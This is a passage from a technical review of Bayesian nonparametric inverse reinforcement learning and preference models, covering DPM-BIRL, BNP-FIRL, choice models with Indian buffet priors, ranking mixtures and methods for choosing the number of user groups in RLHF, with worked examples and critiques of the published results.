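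Their own data partly support this. For thirsty mice in the labyrinth, the Bayesian information criterion, a score that favors good fit and penalizes each extra parameter, was best with two goals, "thirsty" and "tired". Sheng and colleagues applied a different model to the same recordings and chose three. In another experiment, nine mice chose between two water spouts whose roles kept reversing. Two and three goals scored about equally well on the criterion, and Zhu and colleagues chose three because they found the result more biologically meaningful. The mice chose correctly in 86% of trials in the state labelled "exploitation", 64% in "disengaged" and 56% in "exploration". The exploration state usually lasted only a few trials after a reversal, and an analysis with two goals would not have had a separate state for it.

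The argument is convincing for a laboratory that can fit several versions and compare them with what it knows about mice. It is weaker when the demonstrations come from people whose preferences are unknown, because nobody can then say which distinctions are safe to ignore. In the highway example, merging reward functions could group a driver who avoids collisions with one who seeks them. A researcher using a nonparametric prior still chooses α and, in the sticky model, κ, but the data can shift the inferred number of reward functions away from what those settings favor. Zhu and colleagues list handling an unknown number of reward functions as future work.

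Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, provide more recent evidence on the cost of a wrong number. They tested Ess-InfoGAIL, a neural imitation method with a fixed number of behaviours, on a simulated one-legged robot that hops forwards, hops backwards or balances. With the correct setting of three, it sorted the demonstrations perfectly. With six, its agreement with the true grouping fell to 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect and chance is about 0, and with twelve it fell to 0.13. (Ess-InfoGAIL also needs a few labelled examples, which Mone and colleagues duplicated to simulate too large a number, so the test changed more than one setting.)

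### Clustering the behaviour first

Mone and colleagues' method also infers the number of reward functions, but it does so before learning any rewards. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, maps each trajectory to a point. It is trained to place different views of the same trajectory close together and other trajectories farther away. An algorithm then connects nearby points into a graph and looks for densely connected communities. An ordinary single-reward method learns a separate reward function for each community. Mone and colleagues chose this approach partly because nonparametric Bayesian IRL is hard to apply when states and actions are continuous. A resolution setting affects how many communities appear, and they choose it by checking which partitions stay stable as it varies.

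The method recovered the intended number of clusters in several environments, but it found twelve for a two-jointed robot arm with six targets. The arm can reach each target with its elbow bent either way, and the method formed a separate cluster for each posture at each target. Mone and colleagues present this as an advantage, since the data contained twelve behaviours and a user can now choose a posture.

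Twelve is the wrong count of reward types, though. The true reward depends only on how close the fingertip is to the target, so both postures for a target share one reward function. Because one reward explains both, DPM-BIRL would favour grouping them. The split also affected the learned rewards. Mone and colleagues measured their distance from the true reward on a scale from 0, for equivalent rewards, to 1. The average distance was 0.71 for the twelve separate rewards and 0.62 for Ess-InfoGAIL with the correct number. Combining the two rewards for each target by taking the larger value reduced the distance to 0.54, the best result in the comparison, but this required knowing which behavioural clusters shared a goal.

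Other recent work on large continuous data sets has returned to EM. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), a dissertation on learning from students and patients, cites DPM-BIRL and a related maximum entropy method as predecessors but builds on the method of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues. The stated reason for modifying that method is that the original works only with discrete states and a limited set of features, whereas records from tutoring systems and hospitals can have hundreds of continuous features.

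## Counting the features inside one reward function

DPM-BIRL works only if the user can supply features in which every reward is linear. Choi and Kim's 2013 model, BNP-FIRL, relaxes that requirement by building composite features from the user's yes-or-no indicators, called atomic features. Each composite feature with a nonzero weight counts as one value dimension.

### From indicators to a reward

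Four unknowns turn M atomic features into a reward:

- **x** is a list of M switches. If the switch for an indicator is 0, no composite uses it.
- **Z** is a table with M rows and K columns. A 1 in row m, column k puts indicator m into composite k.
- **U** is a table of the same shape. A 1 means that the composite uses the indicator as it stands, and a 0 means that it uses the negation.
- **w** is a list of K weights.

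A composite is true in a state if all its ingredients are true there, and the reward is the weighted sum of the true composites. For example, suppose the indicators are "fast", "police nearby" and "left lane". If the composite's column is (1, 1, 1) in Z and (1, 1, 0) in U, and its switches are (1, 1, 0), the composite is "fast and police nearby". Z includes "left lane", but the composite leaves it out because its switch is off. Changing the U column to (1, 0, 0) gives "fast and no police nearby".

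The prior on Z is an Indian buffet process, each entry of U is a fair coin flip, and the weights are independent. Each switch is on with probability κ, which has its own Beta(β₁, β₂) prior. Z already records which indicators go where, but without the switches the composites would be far too long. With 128 indicators, the Indian buffet process puts an average of α ones in each row, or 128α in the whole table, spread over an expected 5.4α columns. That is about 24 indicators per composite, and a conjunction of 24 conditions is true almost nowhere. If only one switch in twenty is on, the number falls to about one.

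The indicators are the customers in this buffet, so at α = 1 the prior mean is 5.4 composites for 128 indicators, regardless of the number of demonstrations. Doubling the list to 256 indicators, perhaps by using finer distance thresholds, raises the mean to 6.1 even if the designer has observed nothing new about the expert.

The number of distinct conjunctions is also finite, at most 3ᴹ, because each of the M indicators can appear, appear negated or be absent. Two indicators allow nine, including the empty conjunction. Choi and Kim nevertheless use a prior with no upper limit, because Z can contain repeated columns and any number of empty ones. Both can inflate the feature count. Two columns holding the same composite, with weights 3 and 5, give the same reward as one column with weight 8. A column whose indicators are all switched off is, by the usual convention, true everywhere, so it adds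 a constant to the reward and has no effect on behaviour. An analyst should merge the duplicates and drop the empty columns before reporting a number.

### One pass of the sampler

The sampler updates the unknowns in turn, always holding the rest fixed:

1. **Switches.** For each indicator, compute the likelihood of the demonstrations with the switch on and with it off. Multiply the first by β₁ + s and the second by β₂ + M − 1 − s, where s is the number of other switches that are on, and draw the new setting in proportion to the results.
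2. **Negations.** Draw each entry of U in proportion to the likelihood alone, since the prior favours neither value.
3. **Membership.** For each indicator and each composite that contains at least one other indicator, multiply the likelihood of joining by n and the likelihood of staying out by M − n, where n is the number of other indicators in the composite.
4. **New composites.** For each indicator, draw a number of new columns from a Poisson distribution with mean α/M, and draw their negations and weights from the prior. Accept the whole proposal with probability min(1, new likelihood / old likelihood).
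5. **Weights.** Propose a new value for each weight from a normal distribution centred on the old one, and accept it according to the ratio of likelihood times prior.

The third step shows how strongly the prior penalizes long conjunctions. With 31 indicators, the prior odds against an indicator joining a composite that already has two others are 29 to 2, so joining becomes more probable than not only if it improves the log-likelihood by more than about 2.7.

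The paper contains several errors that matter to an implementer. The formula for the switches has M where it should have M − 1, though this makes little difference. The text gives the mean number of new composites as α/m, with m the position of the indicator in the list, while the algorithm box gives α/M. The box is right, because the sampler treats each indicator as if it had arrived last. More seriously, the printed acceptance formula only appends columns and the third step never empties one, so a literal implementation could add composites but never remove one. In the usual form of this move, the new columns replace those that the indicator occupies alone, so the count can also fall. The authors' laboratory distributes MATLAB code on a page titled *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for IRL*.

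As in DPM-BIRL, most of the computation goes into solving the MDP again for each candidate reward. With 31 indicators and four composites, one pass can require solving it about 300 times, although a program can skip entries that do not change the reward.

### Four features for a reward that needs two

Choi and Kim's main test is objectworld, a 32 × 32 grid with coloured objects scattered over it. The agent can move in four directions or stay put, and 30% of its actions fail and send it in a random direction. Each atomic feature states that the nearest object of some colour is closer than some distance. The true reward is 1 in cells less than 3 from colour 1 and less than 2 from colour 2, −2 in cells that meet only the first condition, and 0 elsewhere. Two conjunctions are enough to express it. BNP-FIRL returned four:

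| Composite feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Colour 1 within 3, and colour 2 within 2 | 8.61 |
| Colour 1 within 3, and colour 2 not within 2 | −11.53 |
| Colour 1 within 3, colour 2 not within 2, and colour 3 within 9 | −7.29 |
| Colour 3 not within 9 | 0.51 |

The first two are exactly the conjunctions in the true reward. The other two involve colour 3, which has no effect on the true reward at all. Adding up the weights that apply in each kind of cell gives the learned reward:

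| Kind of cell | True reward | Learned, colour 3 within 9 | Learned, colour 3 farther away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near colours 1 and 2 | 1 | 8.61 | 9.12 |
| Near colour 1 only | −2 | −18.82 | −11.02 |
| Elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |

Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change the best policy, so only the ratio of the gain to the loss matters, with both measured from the neutral cells. When colour 3 is within 9, the ratio is 8.61 to −18.82, or 1 to −2.19, close to the true 1 to −2. When colour 3 is farther away, it is 8.61 to −11.53, or 1 to −1.34. The model has split one penalty between two features, so a reader of the table would wrongly conclude that the expert minds colour 1 more when colour 3 is nearby.

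An agent that follows this reward will still seek the good cells and avoid the bad ones, so its EVD can be low even though the count is twice what it should be. A low EVD is therefore not evidence that the count is right. Even the right count would not determine what the dimensions are. For example, weights of −2 on "near colour 1" and 3 on "near colours 1 and 2" reproduce the true reward exactly, but these two features give a rather different description of the expert's values.

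The four features come from the single sample with the highest posterior probability. Choi and Kim averaged the reward over all samples, but feature tables with different numbers of columns have no meaningful average. They did not report how often the sampler visited two, three or five composites, which would have been more informative about the number of features.

An older method, FIRL, returned 21 features on the objectworld problem, compared with BNP-FIRL's four. FIRL (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010, *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*) also builds conjunctions from supplied indicators, but with a regression tree, so exactly one composite applies in each state. The tree structure explains only part of the excess, because a tree would need just six leaves to represent BNP-FIRL's four overlapping features, and three would be enough for the true reward.

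Levine and colleagues' highway tests contain another example of plausible behaviour produced by the wrong features. Their "lawful" expert avoids speeding in the right lane and drives at an average speed of 2.410. A rival method that builds features by boosting matched that average when started from a relevant speed indicator, while FIRL averaged 2.314. But the boosted policy sometimes sped in the right lane, and its average feature values were further from the expert's, at a distance of 0.088 against 0.025 for FIRL.

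### A competitor without a feature list

BNP-FIRL's closest rival in these experiments is GPIRL, which Levine, Popović and Koltun introduced in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011). It has no conjunctions. It treats the reward as an unknown function of the features and assumes that states with similar features have similar rewards. The covariance between the rewards of two states with features x and y is

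k(x, y) = b exp(−½ Σ λⱼ (xⱼ − yⱼ)²)

where b sets the overall variance and λⱼ is the relevance of feature j. (The full version adds a small noise term.) Fitting the model pushes λⱼ towards zero for features that make no difference to the reward. The result is a measure of how much each input matters, with no explicit list of combinations. Counting the large relevances would answer a different question from counting composites. A reward that depends only on "fast and police nearby" has two relevant inputs but one value dimension.

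Choi and Kim compared the methods on ten random objectworlds. They also tested each learned reward on ten further grids to see whether it carried over to new layouts. When the expert acted optimally, BNP-FIRL and GPIRL had similar EVDs, and BNP-FIRL beat FIRL. When the expert acted at random 20% of the time, BNP-FIRL beat both. FIRL did worse here because it assumes an optimal expert. Levine and colleagues found that with imperfect demonstrations it learned an overly complex reward that made the expert's mistakes optimal.

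The advantage over GPIRL is harder to explain. Choi and Kim suspect that the Boltzmann likelihood is particularly robust to noise, but GPIRL also has a probabilistic model of imperfect experts. Averaging could matter as much, since BNP-FIRL averages over many sampled rewards and GPIRL uses one best fit. Budhraja and Oates (2016), in *Neuroevolution-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that BNP-FIRL's average reward predicted actions significantly better than its most probable sample.

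GPIRL performed slightly better on the highway task. The road has three lanes, the car has four speeds, and the expert avoids speeds 3 and 4 within two spaces of a police vehicle. Choi and Kim supplied 31 indicators and 200 steps of driving. Both methods recovered rewards that looked very similar to the true one, while FIRL's looked very different.

The count also depends on which indicators the designer chooses. This test has separate distance indicators for police cars and police motorcycles, so the rule against speeding near police takes two conjunctions, one for a nearby police car and one for a nearby police motorcycle with no police car. The rule would need only one conjunction if a single indicator covered all police vehicles.

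In Budhraja and Oates's separate tests on 16 × 16 grids, BNP-FIRL generally predicted the expert's actions better than GPIRL when actions sometimes failed. GPIRL did better in one of the two settings without failures and was faster in all four settings. They also tested 4 × 4 grids with one to four goals placed by hand. BNP-FIRL chose the wrong action in 23% of states with one goal, 33% with two, 41% with three and 50% with four. Guessing among five actions would be wrong 80% of the time. The indicators on these grids encode only rows and columns, so identifying one cell can take a conjunction of four indicators, and each additional goal needs another conjunction.

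### Nine features for ten taxi drivers

In the only test on real behaviour, Choi and Kim matched GPS records of 500 trips by ten San Francisco taxis, 1,137 miles in all, to a map of 20,531 road segments. Each trip has its own destination and therefore its own MDP, but all trips share the same features and weights. The features are indicators for road type, speed limit, number of lanes, one-way roads and turn angle. Choi and Kim required all weights to be negative, so that every segment lowers the total reward and the driver wants to arrive.

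| Method | Turns predicted | Share of route predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.1% | 32.9% |
| Weights set from feature counts | 83.8% | 43.4% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 80.3% | 42.8% |
| Bayesian IRL, most probable reward | 85.0% | 46.9% |
| BNP-FIRL, average reward | 86.3% | 48.7% |

The figures come from five-fold cross-validation. FIRL and GPIRL are missing because Choi and Kim saw no simple way to adapt them to many MDPs with a shared reward. The useful comparison is with ordinary Bayesian IRL, which had all the indicators but could not combine them. BNP-FIRL beat it by 1.3 percentage points on turns and 1.8 on routes, and the individual figures have standard errors between 0.2 and 0.9. The gain is small but fairly certain on turns, and less certain on routes.

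A possible reason is that six of the nine features BNP-FIRL learned are single indicators or their negations, which a linear model can express just as well. The largest penalties are −2.40 for a hard left turn, −1.98 for most turns on a highway and −1.38 for a speed limit above 40 mph. The highway feature is a real conjunction because it exempts soft right turns, which drivers need to take exit ramps. It also includes the condition "not a secondary street", which is redundant because a highway segment is not a secondary street.

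The drivers seem to avoid fast roads. Choi and Kim interpret the table as showing that drivers prefer primary streets, with a weight of −0.11, to highways, with a weight of −0.27. They attribute this to the short trips, which averaged 2.27 miles. But a road's total penalty depends on all the features that apply to it, and another feature has a weight of −0.41 on any two-way road that is not a highway. A two-way primary street therefore has a penalty of at least 0.52 per segment, while a one-way highway with a limit of 30 to 40 mph has a penalty of only 0.27. If the highway's limit is above 40 mph, its penalty rises to 1.65, making it the worse option.

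It is also unclear whether the count of nine reflects the drivers or the prior, because the paper does not give the value of α it used. With 18 indicators and α = 1, the prior mean is 3.5 composites, and the prior probability of nine or more is about 1%. At α = 2.6, the prior mean is about nine.

### Preferences that conjunctions describe badly

Some simple preferences cannot be described briefly using conjunctions of features. In *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015) tested one such preference with Binaryworld, a grid of red and blue cells in which the indicators give the colour of each cell in the surrounding 3 × 3 block. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine cells are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. A neural network with two hidden layers learned this rule well, GPIRL needed many more demonstrations,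 and BNP-FIRL did comparatively badly.

252 conjunctions are enough for an accurate model, one for each of the 126 arrangements with four blue cells and the 126 with five. Wulfmeier and colleagues put the number at 2⁹, or 512, but the other arrangements have a reward of zero and need no conjunction. Even 252 is far too many for a prior with a mean of 2.8 composites from nine indicators at α = 1. If the designer had supplied one indicator for "exactly four blue cells" and one for "exactly five", the same reward would have had two value dimensions.

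### Selection or discovery

Hahn and Zoubir (2017), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature and Policy Learning for Decision-Making*, object that BNP-FIRL assumes the features are known, so it performs feature selection more than feature learning. This slightly understates the value of the conjunctions, which can express preferences that the separate indicators cannot, but they are right about what limits the model. If nobody writes an indicator for police vehicles, the model cannot learn one from data, and the sampler will fit the expert's braking as closely as possible with indicators for lanes and civilian cars. The inferred number is then the number of composites needed given an inadequate set of indicators, and the posterior does not reveal that an indicator is missing.

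Hahn and Zoubir's alternative learns the features themselves. It describes each observed state as a sum of hidden features, uses a buffet prior to infer how many there are, and gives each feature its own tendency towards certain actions. This yields policies rather than rewards, so an agent could not use it to replan when the environment changes. When observations have many dimensions, the model's fit to the states can also outweigh its fit to the actions, and in the worst case the actions have no effect on the inference. A reward version would have the same problem. To correct for it, Hahn and Zoubir multiply the weight of each action by the number of dimensions. Without such a correction, the model counts the features that describe traffic well, whether or not the driver cares about them. Hahn and Zoubir also merge features whose correlation exceeds 0.9, because noise tends to produce near-duplicates.

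Neural approaches answer the objection, but they no longer count the features. Wulfmeier and colleagues showed that a network with wider filters could learn spatial features from the raw grid, although it needed more demonstrations than with ready-made features. Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, stack several layers of Gaussian processes so that the model learns abstract features along with the reward. In both cases, the size of a hidden layer doesn't measure how many things the expert values. Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki keep an explicit list of features, but they generate it automatically as polynomials of the state variables and then select from it. This saves the designer some work, but the candidates are still functions of what the sensors record.

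Language models can now propose features missing from the list. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes ALGAE, a method that starts with an incomplete set of features, fits a reward and computes the best trajectory for it. A language model (GPT-4o in the experiments) compares this trajectory with the human demonstration, names the feature most likely to explain the difference and writes code to calculate it. IRL then refits the weights, and the process repeats until the two trajectories agree. On three small grid tasks with new goals, the learned rewards scored 0.99 to 1.00, where 1 is the best possible trajectory. They scored 0.90 on a task where a robot arm had to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop.

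This is the most direct reply to the selection objection, but it is weaker as a way of counting. ALGAE keeps one growing list and gives no distribution over its length, which depends on when the cycle stops. In the simulations, the stopping rule measured the distance between trajectories in terms of the true features, which a real user would not have. Peng and colleagues suggest that a person should ideally make that judgment. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) goes further by having language models write the entire reward function as code, in an evolutionary search guided by expert trajectories. People can inspect such a program, but the number of value dimensions in it depends on how one divides up the code.

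Other recent systems use language to select features. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a language model marks which parts of the state matter for an instruction, and training penalises a reward that depends on the rest. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) addresses features that the demonstrations leave unclear. If a feature hardly varies across demonstrations, the person is probably controlling it. Wide variation is ambiguous, because the person may not care about the feature or may have found it hard to demonstrate. The robot then names the unclear feature in plain language and asks for demonstrations that address it.

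## Counting dimensions from choices and comparisons

*A Choice Model with Infinitely Many Latent Features* (Görür, Jäkel and Rasmussen, 2006) presents the oldest model in this line of work. The model infers the features of a set of options, and how much each feature matters, using only records of which option people chose. The features are unnamed, so an analyst has to work out what each one represents by looking at which options have it.

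### Choosing by elimination

The model builds on elimination by aspects, a theory of choice that the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1972. Each option has some aspects, which are yes-or-no features, and each aspect has a positive weight. Someone choosing a phone picks an aspect at random, with heavier aspects more likely to come up, and discards every phone that lacks it. She repeats this with the remaining phones until only one is left. For two options, the procedure reduces to one formula:

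P(i chosen over j) = U(i, j) / (U(i, j) + U(j, i))

where U(i, j) is the total weight of the aspects that i has and j lacks. Aspects that both options share drop out. If no two options share an aspect, this is the Bradley-Terry model, with exp(R) equal to an option's total weight.

An example of Tversky's shows what the shared aspects add. One travel agency offers trips to Paris and Rome, and another offers the same two trips with a small bonus. A customer likes the two cities equally. Suppose that each city has a weight of 1 and the bonus 0.01. Paris with the bonus always beats plain Paris, because 0.01 / (0.01 + 0) = 1. Against plain Rome it wins only 1.01 / 2.01 of the time, or 50.2%. The Bradley-Terry model cannot produce both numbers. If plain Paris and plain Rome tie, they have the same reward, so any third option has to beat both equally often. (The table in the paper has 52% where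 the stated weights give 50.2%. A bonus worth about a tenth of a trip would produce that figure.)

The aspects have an Indian buffet process prior, in which options are the customers and aspects are the dishes. Each aspect's weight has an exponential prior with mean 1. Görür and colleagues also assume that people choose at random 1% of the time, so that one careless answer cannot rule out an otherwise good set of aspects. Everyone shares a single set of weights, so the aspects are value dimensions of the whole population.

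### Adding a feature of unknown weight

Earlier models with a buffet prior had a convenient property called conjugacy. A formula averaged over every possible weight of a new feature, so the sampler could decide whether to add the feature without picking a weight for it. The elimination formula has no such average. For each option in turn, Görür and colleagues' sampler therefore does the following:

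1. For each feature that at least one other option has, it draws the entry in the table by the same rule as BNP-FIRL's membership step, with options in place of indicators.
2. It sets aside the features that only this option has and prepares five slots. The weights of those features go into some of the slots, and fresh draws from the prior fill the rest.
3. It computes the posterior probability of all 2⁵ = 32 ways of switching the slots on or off, and draws one.

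After each pass through the options, the sampler updates each weight with a Metropolis-Hastings step and redraws α from a gamma distribution that depends on the current number of features. The total number of features has no cap, because every option gets five slots on every pass. Each extra slot doubles the number of combinations to evaluate, so ten slots would require 1,024.

Weighing 32 alternatives at once gives a useful feature more chances to be added than BNP-FIRL's all-or-nothing proposals do. This is practical because computing a choice probability takes only a few additions and doesn't require solving an MDP. The sampler still got stuck sometimes, so Görür and colleagues gave every option one permanent feature of its own, whose weight could shrink to almost zero.

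### Thirty features for nine celebrities

In the travel example, with 100 simulated choices per pair, the model found one feature shared only by the Paris trips and another shared only by the Rome trips. It split the bonus into two features, one for each city, with similar weights. Three features generated the data, but four fit them exactly as well. Because the customer values the cities equally, one shared bonus gives the same probabilities for every pair as two separate bonuses of the same size. More choices among these trips would not distinguish the two explanations.

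The real data came from a 1971 experiment in which people said which of two celebrities they would rather talk to for an hour. There were three politicians, three athletes and three film stars. Görür and colleagues left out each of the 36 pairs in turn and predicted it from the rest:

| Model | Number of features | Average error (negative log-likelihood) |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | none | 17.57 |
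| Bradley-Terry | 9 | 4.66 |
| Elimination by aspects, fixed number | 12 | 4.50 |
| Elimination by aspects, fixed number | 15 | 4.31 |
| Hand-built: one feature per person, one per profession | 12 | 3.95 |
| Buffet prior | 30 to 50 | 3.92 |
| Observed proportions (best possible) | none | 2.89 |

The buffet prior did as well as the features a psychologist would have written down, without using any information about professions. But 30 to 50 is an implausible count of the things people look for in a conversation. The data consist of only 36 proportions, so some runs used more features than there were data points. The prior does not explain the high count, since its mean is 2.8 features for nine options at α = 1, and even allowing for uncertainty about α, it gives 30 or more features a probability of about 1 in 9,000. The count is probably high because many small, overlapping features let the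 model adjust its predictions for individual proportions more finely than a few large ones could.

Görür and colleagues see the large number of features as a strong argument for a nonparametric prior, since nobody would have guessed it beforehand. The results in the table only partly support this argument. The fixed model with 12 features did worse than the hand-built model, which also had 12, so the limit on features cannot have been its only problem. The researchers did not test a fixed model with 40 features. They also acknowledge that different feature tables can give the same choice probabilities, which makes individual samples hard to interpret, and they recommend using the model to predict choices and to measure how similar the options are.

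### Groups of people who rank alike

A Dirichlet process can account for differences between the choosers, which the celebrity model ignores. Economists had the idea early. Burda, Harding and Hausman (2008), in *A Bayesian Mixed Logit-probit Model for Multinomial Choice*, put a DP prior in a model of choices among several options. The most informative application is to rankings. Caron, Teh and Murphy (2014), in *Bayesian nonparametric Plackett-Luce models for the analysis of preferences*, analysed all 53,757 applications to Irish degree programmes in the year 2000. Each applicant ranked up to ten of 533 programmes. (Mixtures are harder to recover from shorter lists, and sometimes impossible.)

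The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. At each step, the applicant picks from the remaining programmes with probability proportional to their desirability. If three programmes have desirabilities 3, 2 and 1, the probability of ranking them in that order is 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3. In the mixture, each group of applicants has its own desirabilities, and the DP does not fix the number of groups in advance.

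Caron and colleagues let the pool of programmes be infinite as well, because new ones appear every year. They link every group's desirabilities to a common parent distribution so that different groups can contain the same programme. If each group instead drew its programmes independently from a smooth distribution over the pool, no two groups would ever share one. Any two applicants who both listed medicine in Cork would then have to belong to the same group, and the model would collapse into a few huge groups. A parameter sets how closely groups resemble the parent. Larger values may also favour more groups, so the number of groups depends on more than the concentration parameter.

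Caron and colleagues report 26 clusters with more than ten members. Twenty-five have between 1,225 and 3,325 applicants, and the last is a mixed cluster of 47. These sizes add up to 53,580, which leaves 177 applicants in clusters of ten or fewer, so there must be at least 18 more clusters. The total is therefore 25, 26 or at least 44, depending on the smallest group one counts. An earlier analysis chose the number with the Bayesian information criterion, which Caron and colleagues criticise for missing small groups. But apart from the cluster of 47, the smallest cluster they report contains over 2% of all applicants.

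The large clusters make sense. Some follow a subject, such as medicine, law or construction. Others follow a place, such as the Cork cluster, which includes arts, computer science and commerce. Computer science has one cluster for Dublin and another for the rest of the country. Each cluster is a reward type, and most of these types reflect subject, location or both. A model of value dimensions might therefore describe the same applicants with far fewer components.

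Caron and colleagues also tested the common belief in Ireland that students choose programmes by prestige. If they did, one cluster should combine medicine and law, which both require very high exam results, but no cluster did. This is good evidence that no sizeable group of students cares mainly about prestige, but weak evidence against prestige as a value dimension. If everyone cared about it a little, prestigious programmes would be more desirable within every cluster, and no separate cluster would appear.

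Statisticians are still developing such models. *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data* (2026) combines a Dirichlet process with the Mallows model. In the Mallows model, each group has a consensus ranking, and rankings further from it are less likely.

### How recent systems choose the number of groups

Developers of language models collect comparisons on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between two responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to score well on it. The standard method fits one reward to everybody, but many researchers now adapt it to individuals or groups. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sorts these methods by whether they adapt the model during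 training, adapt it during use, or build a model of the user. When the methods use groups, the number of groups usually comes from outside the reward model. *MiCRo* (2025), for example, describes a mixture of a fixed number, K, of Bradley-Terry models in proportions that depend on the prompt.

The best case for fixing the number comes from robotics. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, point out that powered exoskeletons for medical use need software validation and clinical evaluation in the United States, so a company cannot validate a different policy for every customer. The company instead decides how many policies it can support, and the paper's algorithm, PREC, divides users into that many groups. PREC first trains a network on everyone's recorded movements, without preference labels. It then groups the users with a version of EM in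 which each user belongs mainly to one group but also counts slightly towards the others, which keeps small groups from overfitting.

Kim and colleagues tested PREC with 30 scripted users on four simulated robots. Every user scored movements on the same three features with different weights, so there were three value dimensions regardless of the number of groups. Three measures of quality pointed to different numbers:

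- The silhouette score, which compares each user's distance to her own group with her distance to the nearest other group, was best with two groups (0.64, against 0.61 with three and 0.54 with five).
- The Calinski-Harabasz index, the ratio of the spread between groups to the spread within them, was slightly better with three (411) than with two (406) or five (383).
- With noise-free labels, three and five groups both beat all competing methods on every robot, judged by average satisfaction, by the satisfaction of the worst-off 30%, and by a measure that balances the two. Two groups did not do so consistently.

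A company that chose two groups by silhouette would therefore have given up some satisfaction. It could not have computed these scores, because they use the users' true weights.

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, did choose by silhouette. They simulated 60 raters in three groups of 20, who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. They represented each rater by the length and the embedding (a list of numbers that encodes meaning) of the answers she preferred. Then they ran k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, for k from 2 to 6. Three won with a silhouette of 0.199. For one person, the silhouette is

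(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is her average distance to her own group and b is her average distance to the nearest other group. A value of 0.2 means that her own group is 80% as far away as the next one, so the groups barely separate. The clusters agreed with the true groups at 0.443 on a scale where 1 is perfect and chance is about 0. Gopinadh and colleagues consider this support for k = 3, but with real raters nobody would know the true groups. Separate reward models raised accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9%, although the first figure is below the 50% of a coin toss, so part of the gain reflects a poor baseline. They leave adaptive selection of the number to future work.

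Silhouette scores are also undefined for a single group, so a search that uses them starts at two groups and cannot return a single reward function shared by everyone. A DP posterior can assign high probability to a single group.

With real annotators, the evidence for groups is weaker. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, learned an embedding for each of 21 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, and split them into two groups without giving a criterion for the number. The two groups' reward models picked the preferred summary 53.2% and 52.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a single model. The similarities between annotators also depended on the embedding's length. With 8 numbers per person, several pairs had correlations of 0.75 or more, but with 16 the highest they mention is 0.45. *Personalized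 Benchmarking* (2026) reports three clusters among 115 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. That number also came from a silhouette analysis, but the users were clustered by writing style, so people in the same cluster need not have the same preferences.

### A threshold in place of a number

Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, assume that the number of groups is unknown and never estimate it. Their method, Off-C²PL, first fits a vector of reward weights to each person separately, with a margin of error. It then links two people if

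distance between their weights < γ̂ − c × (sum of their margins of error)

where γ̂ is a threshold that the user picks and c sets how cautious the method is. Each person's final estimate pools her data with that of everyone directly linked to her. Suppose two people's weights are 0.3 apart, γ̂ is 0.5 and c is 1. With margins of 0.05 each, the right-hand side is 0.4 and the method links them. With margins of 0.15, it is 0.2 and they stay separate.

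Under Liu and colleagues' rule, people with little data therefore remain on their own, whereas a DP will most likely assign someone whose choices are uninformative to the largest group. The rule avoids imposing the majority's values on unusual people, but it gives the least help to those with the fewest comparisons.

The threshold takes over the role of the number. A higher γ̂ links more people, which reduces random error but adds bias when their preferences differ. If γ̂ is no larger than the smallest true difference between groups, the bias disappears, but users rarely know that difference. (In the discussion of the experiments, the effects of low and high thresholds are the wrong way round.)

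On real annotators' comparisons of Reddit summaries, Off-C²PL's loss relative to the best policy was 86% smaller than with separate fitting and 61% smaller than with k-means. With 40 simulated users in eight groups, its loss was 88% smaller than with k-means but only 3% smaller than with separate fitting. Liu and colleagues set the number of k-means clusters to the square root of the number of users, or about six, so the simulated comparison with k-means partly reflects the wrong number of clusters.

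### Why language models lack an open prior

No published work from 2024 to 2026 seems to put a Dirichlet process or Indian buffet process prior directly on human feedback for language models. The closest may be the Bayesian non-negative reward model, which breaks a reward into latent factors.

The computation needed for inference is an obvious reason. Caron and colleagues ran their sampler for 20,000 passes, and the work in each pass grows with the product of the number of programmes, clusters and applicants and the list length, which is about 7 billion for their data. Each step was simple arithmetic, whereas Shashidhar and colleagues' reward model has 1.3 billion parameters. A DP sampler would have to score every person's comparisons under every group's model and then adjust all the models, thousands of times. Starting a new group would also mean drawing a reward function from the prior,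 and a network with random weights doesn't predict anyone's choices.

But this cannot be the whole explanation, because one version needs much less computation. Liu and colleagues represent each response by 768 fixed numbers from a language model and learn only a linear reward on top. For 42 annotators with 1,000 comparisons each, scoring all the comparisons under one group's reward takes about 32 million multiplications. Five groups and 20,000 sampler passes would take about 3 trillion, which an ordinary computer can manage. A random draw of 768 weights would still rarely fit any annotator's choices, so the sampler would need better proposals for new groups, perhaps from a quick fit to one person's data.

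The infinite-feature choice model learns a row of features for each option. This works for nine celebrities whom people compare repeatedly, but almost every response from a language model is new and may appear in only one comparison. A buffet prior for this feedback would need to assign features to people instead of responses, or compute each response's features from its text.

### Open, fixed or continuous

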